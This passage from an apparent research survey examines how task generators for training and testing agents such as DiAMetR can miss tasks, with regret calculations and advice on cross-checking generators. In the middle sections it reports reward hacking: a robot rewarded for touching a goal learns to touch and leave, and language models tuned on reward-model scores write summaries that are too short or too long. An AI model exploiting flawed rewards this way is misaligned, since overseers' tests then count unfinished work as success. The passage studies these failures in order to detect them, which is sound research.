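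### The cost of leaving tasks out

Ajay and colleagues' simplified explorer, which searches at random until it finds the goal, shows how much missing training tasks can cost. Let $a$ be the share of test goals outside the usual region and $b$ the share for which the explorer trained. Compared with an explorer trained for the correct share, its extra regret is

$$\left(c+\frac1c-2\right)\sqrt{a(1-a)\,N_{\text{in}}\,N_{\text{out}}}, \qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{1/b-1}{1/a-1}},$$

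where $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of possible goals inside and outside. When $b$ is correct, $c$ is 1 and the extra regret is zero. The table assumes that the two numbers are equal and that 20% of test goals lie outside:

| Share of training goals outside | Episodes needed, relative to the best explorer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 11.7 |
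| 0 | infinite |

If even one training goal in ten thousand lies outside, and training is long enough to include such goals, the explorer searches there slowly instead of not at all. The exact share matters much less. If 10% of test goals lie outside, an explorer trained for a 20% share needs only about 3% more episodes than the best explorer. This is why DiAMetR needs only a few policies at well-spaced levels.

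The analysis assumes that the trainer knows every possible goal, that the robot can reach them all, and that the extra training goals are spread evenly over the whole outside region. It doesn't involve a learned generator. If a generator never produces goals in the south, the explorer trained on its goals has infinite regret there at every level of robustness. The theory gives a strong reason to train on outside tasks, but no evidence that a learned model can supply all of them.

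### One generator for training and testing

Missing tasks are harder to notice when one generator supplies both the training and test tasks. Suppose a generator produces goals throughout the ring between radius 0.5 and 0.7, except in the southern quarter. A robot trains on these goals and then reaches 95% of new goals from the same generator. If it reaches none of the goals in the southern quarter, its success rate over the whole ring is only about 71%. Testing on more goals from the generator would make the 95% estimate more precise but no closer to 71%.

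Errors shared by training and testing cause the same problem. If the real task is to stay at the goal but the decoder gives full reward for touching it, the robot learns to touch the goal and leave. A test that uses the same decoder will count this as a success.

Work on reward models shows that the problem can persist when the training and test models differ. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of the same data, then used one to train a language model and the other to judge it. The two reward models' scores diverged as the language model moved away from its original behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the problem, because the two reward models had the same pretraining.

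Their own results support this. They had each reward model pick the best of several answers, then scored its choice with the other models. Models that shared the first model's pretraining seed scored the choice higher than models with a different seed. Making the models larger did not remove this difference.

### A second generator

A second generator can reveal some of the tasks the first one misses, depending on how much their gaps overlap. If each misses a quarter of the tasks outside training, and their gaps are independent, they both miss only about 6% of those tasks. If they have the same gaps, the second generator reveals none of the tasks the first one missed.

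Changing the random seed may not make the models in an ensemble independent enough. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models and found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in later training. Both worked better than a single model, but some errors remained because every member made them. Language models trained on the combined scores wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality.

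Changing a task generator's built-in structure or data source would probably help more. For example, a tester could take a robot trained on DiAMetR's imagined goals and give it tasks written by a language model. If the robot failed a valid task, that would be real evidence of a gap. A good score would be weaker evidence that there is no gap, since both generators might leave out the same kind of task.

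### Hand-made and real tasks

The evaluations of DiAMetR, LDM and TAVT are not directly circular, because researchers chose the test tasks by hand and ran them in the real environments. But the generator and the test tasks can still share the designers' assumptions. DiAMetR's decoder is designed for tasks that involve reaching one location, and every test task in the experiments with imagined rewards is of that kind. In the wind experiment, the decoder is designed for tasks that differ by a constant push, and the test tasks differ in the same way. These tests show that DiAMetR can extend a known pattern, but not how it would cope with two goals or a forbidden area, because neither the generator nor the tests include such tasks.

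It would help to get test tasks from someone who did not design the generator, or from the robot's actual work. Tasks from real work also leave gaps, since rare situations may not occur while the tester is collecting tasks, but the generator's design does not cause those gaps.

Real tasks are expensive, so a tester may prefer to use a few of them to check whether a larger generated test can be trusted. The best example is Choromanski and colleagues' 2025 study of robots in generated video, whose simulator ranked kinds of scene change better than it predicted success rates. That result is not evidence that imagined reward functions are reliable, because they can fail in other ways.

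A tester could check a task generator in a similar way by running several agents on both the generated tasks and a set of real ones, then comparing the two rankings. With five agents, a random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the real one exactly. Only some of the agents should have trained on the generator's tasks. If those agents rank higher on the generated test than on the real one, they have probably learned the generator's errors along with its tasks.
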